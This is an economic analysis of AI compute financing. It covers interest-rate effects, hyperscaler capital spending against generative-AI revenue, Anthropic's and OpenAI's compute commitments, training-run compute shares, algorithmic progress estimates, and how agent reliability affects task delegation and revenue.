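Higher interest rates have a limited effect on the price of compute. Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so most of a borrower's annual payment repays principal rather than interest. For a five-year loan with equal annual payments, a rise in the interest rate from 5.75 to 8.5 per cent adds about 8 per cent to each payment. Even a rise to 15 per cent would add only about 27 per cent. Buildings last longer, so their financing is more sensitive to interest rates. Over 20 years, the same rise to 8.5 per cent adds 24 per cent to each payment.

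A lab whose model sells well could absorb an extra 8 per cent, but a developer often can't, because it earns only the difference between its return on the project and the interest it pays. Wallstreetcn gives the example of a project that has to return 12 per cent and becomes pointless once borrowing costs nearly as much. The developer may then cancel a data centre that the lab would still have been willing to rent at a higher price, unless the lab renegotiates the lease or builds it with its own cash. After November, Anthropic has enough cash to do some of that.

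### What happened to the compute contracts

Existing contracts hardly changed during the autumn. This is unsurprising, since a lab that has promised to pay whether or not it uses the chips saves nothing by using fewer of them after a bad quarter. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed AI compute contracts, counting optional amounts at their maximum. OpenAI's total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. Anthropic can't cancel $441.7 billion of its total unless a supplier fails to meet its obligations. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its terms.

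Microsoft backed away from several deals to rent computing capacity. It let a contract for Oracle servers run out and has been switching them off, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). The Chinese daily 证券时报 (Securities Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft also declined a large expansion in Texas, left a preliminary agreement for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia, and cancelled a $3 billion British project.

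The reasons for these decisions were mostly practical, although the decisions look like a pullback. The Oracle servers had older chips, the British site might not have had power until the 2030s, and some Microsoft managers were unhappy with the neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries. Microsoft decided not to renew the Oracle contract well before the autumn's revenue news. OpenAI's finance chief said in November that the company's American expansion would go ahead.

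Neoclouds, which only rent out compute, have more to lose than large clouds if the labs start to cut back. The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term risk to the large cloud companies' contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks neoclouds could suffer if chips become less scarce, because they have expensive debts and need customers to keep leasing. If the autumn's slowdown affects the labs' compute, it would first affect contracts they would otherwise have signed in 2027, and data centres that would have opened a year or two after that.

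## What does spending far ahead of revenue say about the link?

The autumn's disappointing news about the labs' revenue barely changed the hyperscalers' plans. At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still expected combined capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Customers pay for generative AI at a rate of only about $200 billion a year. Spending several times larger than revenue is odd if revenue finances compute.

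### The size of the gap

Planned spending grew during the year. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies was a little over $640 billion in January, and in April Axios put the hyperscalers' expected capex at nearly $700 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. For 2027 they have said only that spending will rise, "meaningfully" in Amazon's case, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) cites a lower consensus forecast from the bond investor PIMCO, of $870 billion for the five largest cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected AI capex across the whole industry to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output.

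The $200 billion is a rounded run rate from Exponential View. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarised the firm's report, gives the run rate as $175 billion and AI companies' revenue over the previous 12 months as $110 billion. Spending is therefore between five and nine times revenue, depending on the measure used.

Exponential View also tried to count each dollar only once. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $57 of it for computing, the two companies together report $157 of revenue, although the bank has paid only $100. Adding their revenues therefore makes the gap between spending and revenue look smaller than it is. Adding Anthropic's $57 to Amazon's capex makes the gap look larger than it is, because the $57 is rent on machines that Amazon has already bought.

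Published revenue figures vary widely for reasons like these. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four figures for 2025, ranging from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.48 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A total that includes data-centre equipment isn't useful here, because that equipment is also part of the capex it would be compared with.

### Why a year's spending and a year's sales don't match

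A chip that a company buys in 2026 will earn money for several years. Alphabet, Google's parent, spreads the cost of its servers over six years and the cost of its data centres over seven to 40 years. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter. If the whole industry spent $1 trillion in those proportions and used the same lifetimes, it would write off between $117 billion and $158 billion a year at first.

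Much of the money also goes into machines that aren't running yet. Epoch AI assumes a gap of one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use, and buildings take longer. Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Texas and Louisiana, but it won't start leasing them until 2028 and 2029. Revenue in 2026 therefore comes largely from equipment that companies bought in 2025 or earlier, when they were spending much less. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, only a fifth more than in the latest quarter.

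Some of the equipment has nothing to do with selling chatbots or coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many of Meta's chips run the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see, so the income from them appears as advertising revenue. Smaller labs and companies that run freely downloadable models use part of the compute outside these five labs, and their sales do belong in the $200 billion. The hyperscalers' capex also includes things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, AWS.

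### How much revenue does $1 trillion of equipment need?

A break-even calculation allows for the life of the equipment. If companies write off $1 trillion of assets over five years, they need $200 billion a year just to recover the purchase price, before paying for power and staff or earning any return. More generally,

$$\text{revenue needed per year} = \frac{\text{cost of assets} / \text{life in years}}{\text{margin}}$$

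where the margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. The table gives the revenue needed each year for $1 trillion of assets.

| Asset life | 40% margin | 60% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $833 billion | $556 billion | $417 billion |
| 5 years | $500 billion | $333 billion | $250 billion |
| 8 years | $313 billion | $208 billion | $156 billion |

On Epoch AI's figures for a typical data centre, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of capacity, which costs roughly $24 billion a year in power and upkeep. If those were the only running costs, a fully rented site could break even over five years with a margin of almost 90 per cent before counting the upfront investment. Idle chips, salaries and discounts lower that margin. Investors also want a return, and 10 per cent a year would raise the annual revenue needed to recover $1 trillion over five years, at a 60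 per cent margin, from $333 billion to $440 billion.

The owners of the equipment have to earn these sums. If they rent it to a lab, the lab's customers have to pay more than that, because the lab has other costs. If labs rented all of the equipment for $333 billion a year and spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic has in 2026, they would need annual sales of about $585 billion. If they rented half of it, they would need about $290 billion, which is 45 per cent more than generative AI brings in now.

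That covers only one year's purchases. If companies kept spending $1 trillion a year, after five years they would be writing off $1 trillion annually. To cover that at a 60 per cent margin, they would need nearly $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. A long asset life only delays when sales must catch up with spending.

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the data centres now in service, and estimates that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of their yearly cost. Revenue would have to grow 64 per cent a year to also cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown much faster than that every year since 2023. The 143 per cent is less reassuring if it includes the labs' rent, because OpenAI paid much of its rent in 2025 with investors'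 money.

### Why are the companies spending so much?

The hyperscalers may be building for AI customers they expect to have. If so, they should raise their plans when orders rise and cut them when orders fall, after a delay for projects already under way. Their explanations fit this. Amazon told investors in October that AWS could grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

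The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Amazon, Google and Meta all raised their spending plans between January and July, while Anthropic's revenue run rate climbed from $9 billion to $65 billion. Anthropic's orders also grew. In late 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, and by September its announced deals totaled as much as $517 billion over a longer period, according to Parekh.

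But the labs' firm orders explain only part of the buildout. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion over ten years, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Five years of payments would total $55 billion, a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026 alone. Amazon must be counting on many other customers, or on Anthropic buying far more than its minimum.

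Another possibility is that advertising, retail and software pay for the data centres, and AI sales hardly matter. Capital spending would then follow the companies' total cash flow and continue through a year of weak AI sales. Meta is the clearest case. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) notes that Meta expects its AI investments to take longer to pay off than its established business. Meta also told investors that its Muse models need to become far cheaper to run before they make a profit. It still plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, about a fifth of the four companies' total.

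But the older businesses are running out of spare cash. PIMCO estimates that capex took 40 per cent of the large cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023 and will take about 94 per cent in 2026 and 2027. For the four companies in Fitzgerald's count, the cash left after capex fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft had any left. Together with Oracle, they have borrowed $326 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. PIMCO's estimates imply operating cash flow of about $925 billion in 2027, which would not cover capex of $1 trillion.

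Investors are also watching the older businesses. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent after its October results, even though its cloud business was booming. Its search revenue had grown 12 per cent, but analysts had expected 15. Some investors fear that AI is drawing people away from Google's search engine, which would weaken the business that pays for Google's data centres.

As this cash runs out, any further growth in spending will have to be funded by AI sales or by lenders and shareholders who expect those sales. Spending on compute should therefore depend more on AI revenue in 2027 than it did in 2024, when a hyperscaler could pay for nearly everything out of its existing profits.

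The companies may also be spending because they're afraid of falling behind. A company with that fear would match its rivals' spending even if it expected a poor return, and would stop only when they did. All four expect to spend more in 2027, but a surge in orders at each of them could explain that too. Meta is a better example of rivalry, because it raised its plans without a large cloud business to serve. Google fits the explanation less well, because it rents huge amounts of capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. A company that cared mainly about having the best model would keep those chips for itself. Microsoft turned down several large leases, which also seems unlikely for a company afraid of falling behind.

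October was a weak test of this. None of the four companies reported cutting its plans for lack of demand, but the bad news about the labs' revenue was only about two weeks old. The companies had already spent about 70 per cent of the year's budget, and they knew their own order books better than the public did. Some of the spending would also be hard to stop. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of obligations that were mostly leases yet to begin. The figures the companies give for 2027 will be more informative, especially if the labs' sales stay weak over the winter.

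On the evidence so far, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building mainly for AI sales they expect, and have paid for the construction with money from their older businesses. Meta's spending depends much less on AI sales.

### What the labs have promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments, most of which are for compute, range from about $440 billion to $900 billion because they cover different contracts and periods. The main totals come from Tully, Kahn, KSL, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

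| Amount | What it covers | Filing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven contracts, worth $630 billion, that Anthropic can't cancel | October prospectus | Tully |
| $451.6 billion | All commitments that it expects to incur by the end of 2030 | 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |
| $475 billion | Minimum cloud purchases, without chip leases | October prospectus | Kahn |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners over about a decade | Confidential prospectus, reported in September | KSL |
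| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments, some lasting until 2045 | 2 November amendment | Radar Digital |
| $900.9 billion | An update of the $895.4 billion | 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The two smallest figures are close only by coincidence, since the $441 billion excludes anything Anthropic can cancel and the $451.6 billion excludes everything after 2030.

Some of these commitments bind Anthropic much less than others. The $518 billion includes up to $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, now part of SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, listed a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. That would total about $45 billion, but because of the 90-day notice period, Anthropic is certain to owe only about $3.75 billion at any time. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion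 is under agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding its own financing. This leaves about $680 billion of firmer obligations. The total omits $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

OpenAI's figures are even less firm. According to Parekh, the company forecasts spending about $750 billion on compute through 2030, but it hasn't necessarily contracted to spend that much. Global Rift puts the infrastructure deals that Altman has signed at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

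A lab can adjust its compute to its revenue until it signs a contract, after which it needs enough revenue to pay for the compute. Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion of the $451.6 billion by September 2027, which leaves $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year, from then to the end of 2030. If compute keeps taking 57 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic's revenue will have to average about $205 billion a year over that period. To reach that average from its October 2026 run rate of $80 billion, its revenue would have to grow a little over 40 per cent a year. That is far slower than its growth in any year so far, but much faster than its growth between July and September.

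In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Kahn, or about two cents for each dollar of cloud computing it had agreed to buy. Global Rift reports that two customers provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The company now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. Amodei has said that it plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

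Anthropic's cash also gives it time. Suppose revenue stayed at $80 billion a year and all costs other than compute stayed at about $30 billion, roughly their level in the third quarter. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have spent about $240 billion more than it earned, and it has close to $250 billion in cash. It could honour its existing contracts through four years without growth, but it would have almost nothing left for 2031, when the other half of its commitments begins. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that would let Anthropic postpone some of these payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent.

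The same filing contains unusually direct evidence that revenue brings in capital. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contract. If Anthropic missed the targets, it could lose part of the money even if Google's managers remained confident in the company.

### Railways and fibre

Investors have often paid for infrastructure before it had customers, as in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Global Rift notes that both booms wiped out their investors but left infrastructure that lasted for generations. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four of these ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The three-in-four figure may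 be inflated by hindsight, because people are more likely to remember heavy building as a boom if it ended badly.

Warren and Gildea think AI shares two traits with the booms that failed. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outsiders are paying for much of the building, often with debt. The main difference they see is that earlier builders expanded faster than paying customers arrived, and so far AI companies have not. That could change within two years if the data centres now under construction open before sales have grown enough to fill them.

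Chips also lose their value much faster than railways or fibre. A bankrupt railway's new owners could run trains on its tracks for decades, and internet companies made use of cheap fibre after the telecoms crash. After an AI crash, the surviving labs could rent chips cheaply and might even train larger models for a while at the earlier investors' expense. But most of those chips would be obsolete within five or six years. The buildings and power connections would still be useful, but someone would have to pay for new chips.

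## Does more money lead to larger training runs and more capable models?

More spending makes AI more capable only if labs use it to build better models. Most of the compute a lab pays for doesn't go into final training runs. Chips are also scarce enough that higher prices can absorb part of a bigger budget.

### How fast the labs' compute has grown

Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a ninetyfold increase, or slightly more than fourfold a year. The pace has been steady. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were 329 per cent higher than a year earlier, or 4.3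 times as high.

Anthropic's revenue was far less steady. It grew almost fifteenfold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while compute costs grew fourfold. In logarithmic terms, compute costs rose only about half a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in revenue, whereas the rough estimate of the loop gain assumed a full 1 per cent. But in the third quarter compute costs rose 77 per cent and revenue 47 per cent. Compute probably follows revenue with a delay, because a lab needs time to find and lease chips. It will take another year or two of accounts to tell whether compute responds weakly to revenue or only slowly.

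Computing power grows faster than spending because AI chips have become roughly 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. A lab that triples its spending in a year therefore gets about four times the computing power. Epoch AI found the same fourfold annual growth at OpenAI using a different method. It converted the electrical capacity that OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres into a number of chips, assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled Nvidia's overall sales, with some delay for installation. By this method, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 million to 2.2 million for the later figure.

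The comparison of the two labs' spending has several weaknesses. Both totals include the cost of serving customers, so a busy quarter raises them even if research spending stays flat. Half of Anthropic's bill for the third quarter was for short-term compute, which costs more. If the premium was a third, Anthropic would have paid $8.7 billion for the same machines under long contracts instead of $9.9 billion. OpenAI's total before 2026 also leaves out the compute behind its sales through cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks that including Microsoft's share of that compute would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most. The omission affects the labs' relative size more than their growth rates.

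### How much goes into the final run

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

The newer figures come mostly from Chinese labs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final training runs took 12.2 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending in 2025 (90 per cent interval 6.4 to 23.5), excluding the company's Hailuo video models. Including them raises the share to roughly a fifth, because Hailuo 02 alone took about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final training compute. The higher share is also uncertain, since Hailuo 02 might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

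In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If final training runs still used a tenth of the research half, they accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's compute spending.

Final runs can grow with a lab's spending even if they use only a small share of its compute. If the share stays at 5 per cent, a lab with ten times the compute can make its final run ten times as large. But the share may be falling. According to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, cited in *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole fleet could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

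Anthropic could evidently have afforded larger training runs for most of these models. It may have kept the runs small because a larger model costs more every time a customer uses it. The statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could be exceptions. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so nobody outside the labs knows whether final runs are still growing four- or fivefold a year.

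### Why experiments still matter

A lab uses experiments to learn how to get more out of its final run. Researchers try to predict from small models which methods will still help in a much larger one, because finding out in a large run that a method doesn't work would be far more expensive.

Suppose a lab uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on a final run, and the experiments yield a method that needs a fifth less compute for the same result. The final run is now as good as a 12.5-unit run with the old method. The lab could have got the same improvement in that run by adding 2.5 units, far less than the 90 it used on experiments. But the method also works in later runs. If those total 400 units, the gain is equivalent to another 100 units of compute.

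The size of the largest run therefore understates what revenue buys. It also leaves out models that a lab never releases, such as a large model that produces training data for a smaller one.

A growing share of research compute runs AI agents that do the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That is 64-fold growth in six months, which roughly agrees with OpenAI's figure. If the agents find better training methods, money spent on them improves the next model without making its final training run larger.

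### What compute buys in capability

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each 1 per cent of extra training compute has been associated with a gain of 0.065 points, which works out at 4.5 points for each doubling and 15 points for each tenfold increase. This relationship has stayed close to constant over many orders of magnitude, which makes progress through compute alone increasingly expensive. If a lab gains 4.5 points by going from a $500 million run to a $1 billion run, it needs a $2 billion run to gain the next 4.5 points and a $4 billion run to gain the 4.5 after that.

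Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain corresponds to a little more than a doubling of compute, but better algorithms can also raise the score, so Anthropic didn't necessarily use twice as much.

"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues gauged AI's help with research using two Claude models that Anthropic developed a little over a year apart. The models' scores differed by 16 points, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in effective compute. That increase could have come from four times the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient, or from algorithms twelve times as efficient with no extra training compute. The scores would be the same either way, and outsiders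 rarely know how much compute a lab used.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several independent estimates of algorithmic progress, but these differ and so do not settle the matter. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated different rates for small and frontier-scale models, and Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a single rate. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026) covered the whole process, including the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the annual rates, using 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm.

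| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 2.6 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 6.0 |
| Pretraining (Ho and colleagues) | 3-fold | 27-fold | 7.1 |
| Whole process (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 43-fold | 8.1 |
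| Whole process (Ho) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 15.0 |

If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would add 9.8 points. Compute therefore contributes more than algorithms under every estimate except the highest, where algorithms contribute 50% more than compute.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's tenfold rate includes improvements that a study of pretraining would leave out. But the two estimates for the whole process also differ by a factor of 23 over three years, so coverage can't be the only reason. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, though a method that helps train a tiny model quickly may do little for a frontier model.

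The results of Gundlach and colleagues also make it harder to separate the effects of money and ideas. If some methods help mainly in large runs, a lab that can't afford large runs gains little from them, and part of what we call algorithmic progress depends on compute. Wissner-Gross quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi, who took Anthropic's small training runs as evidence that progress will come from software. Those runs are some evidence that final runs matter less than people thought, but they are weaker evidence that money matters less, because Anthropic was spending billions of dollars on research compute when it found its methods.

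How much a compute shortage would slow progress in algorithms depends on whether researchers can substitute for experiments. If they can, a lab short of chips could hire more people or choose its experiments more carefully. Otherwise, progress would slow whenever growth in the supply of compute did. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

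### How long can the labs outgrow the industry?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). This is slower than the labs' growth. The total computing power of all the chips in place has grown faster, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). That total still reflects a surge in 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold, and it can't keep growing faster than sales for long. If the total tripled to the equivalent of 20 million H100s in 2025, and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

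A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the lab takes a larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, close to the 18 per cent that OpenAI and Anthropic probably used at the end of 2025. If the two labs quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 27 per cent after one year and 36 per cent after two, doubles in about two and a half years, and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five.

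If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the labs' share would double in a year and a half, and they would be using every AI chip in the world after about three and a half years. They would have to slow down well before then, since other companies would still want chips. OpenAI already seems to expect a slower pace. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, compared with threefold before.

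When supply is limited, extra money raises prices as well as adding compute. Suppose there are 100 chips and the labs rent 20 of them. The labs double their budget, and the rent per chip rises by 30 per cent as they outbid other users. They can now rent 31 chips, about 50 per cent more than before. If they had started with 80 chips, they could have added at most 20, or 25 per cent, and spending the whole doubled budget would have raised the rent by at least 60 per cent. In the first half of 2026, the hourly rent for an AI chip rose about 30 per cent. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

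High prices encourage chip makers to produce more, but they need several components at once. In 2025, AI chip production was limited by shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, but not of processors, according to another entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent by May 2026. Supply can still rise sharply when these parts are available. The Google chips that Broadcom shipped in its third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second. They were equivalent to two million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

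The chips also need buildings and electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres could draw as much power as 1.5 million American homes, and 12 gigawatts would supply about 9.5 million homes. Spending more can't speed up a grid connection much if the power company hasn't built the lines yet.

Anthropic's contracts show how long a lab may wait for computing capacity it has agreed to buy. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments to fall due by the end of September 2027. It also rents machines from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, at full delivery. This is more than the $29.2 billion listed for 2027 under its longer-term commitments, a figure that excludes leases that have not yet begun. SpaceX can withdraw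 all of the capacity it rents to Anthropic by the end of May 2027 if it gives 90 days' notice, and most of the conditional capacity won't exist by then.

If demand stays the same, a lab that serves customers more efficiently can use the chips it saves for research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

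Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry does too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 per cent of the world's output today. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without that faster growth, progress would continue because constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and labs could find better algorithms.

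### A training run that waited for other reasons

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had finished selling shares ten days earlier, so it was not short of money.

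The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, about a twentieth of the length of the delay.

An effect this small is plausible. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and it can use the chips it had set aside for pretraining to run experiments or serve customers. The run will also benefit from what researchers learn in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13 per cent more out of the same compute. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it gets 30 per cent more. Other labs can also keep training their own models, so the first dangerous system may not come from Anthropic.

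The estimate covers only the training delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and a model that customers can't buy brings in no revenue. If the pause lasts, some customers may go to other labs, which would have more money for their own research.

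## How much do gains in reliability add to revenue?

When a customer spends more after a lab releases a new model, nobody can tell from the bill which improvement was the reason. A company that uses AI to match invoices with payments, for example, might spend more because the new model is more capable and can handle invoices in foreign currencies, or because it is more reliable and makes fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. The model might also be cheaper or faster, or come with software that flags doubtful matches for a person to check.

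Labs rarely make only one of these changes. Training that helps a model solve harder problems usually also reduces its mistakes on easy ones, and labs often change their prices and software when they release a model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

Reliability also affects the cost of a finished task. Suppose a customer pays $5 per attempt and retries until one works. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a finished task costs $10. If the success rate rises to 80 per cent, the cost falls to $6.25. A lab that charges by use then earns less per finished task, and its revenue grows only if the customer hands over more than 1.6 times as many tasks or the lab raises its price. A gain in reliability adds much revenue only if it brings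 in work that customers weren't giving to the model before.

### Long tasks and delegation

Small gains in reliability can make long tasks feasible, because errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

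Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what failure costs. Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $300, and checking costs $10 either way. With a success rate of *p*, delegating the task pays if

$$100p - 300(1-p) - 10 > 0$$

which means that *p* must exceed 77.5 per cent. Below that, the model isn't worth using even if it's free. In the 100-step task, the model gets there when each step succeeds about 99.75 per cent of the time. A customer would do the work by hand at 99.7 per cent per step and delegate it at 99.8.

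Cheap and thorough checking lowers the success rate at which delegation becomes worthwhile. If the check catches errors before they do any harm, so that a failure costs only $20 in wasted time, delegation is worthwhile above a 25 per cent success rate. Rare disasters can raise this threshold, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. An average cost of $300 per failure might come from 99 failures that cost nothing and one that costs $30,000, and a small firm might refuse that risk at any success rate the model can achieve.

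Revenue can jump if many tasks have similar thresholds. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks and the model's success rate on all of them rises from 77 to 79 per cent. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, the firm delegates 40 more tasks. If 600 of the thresholds lie between 77 and 79 per cent, it delegates 600 more, but the next two points add very little.

Some evidence suggests that tasks bunch together in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that becomes good enough for the shortest of these is therefore nearly good enough for the longest, and customers with similar costs of failure might start delegating all of them at about the same time.

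### How reliable are agents?

The evaluation group METR produces the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. It gives them software tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

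METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the length at any success rate *p* as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

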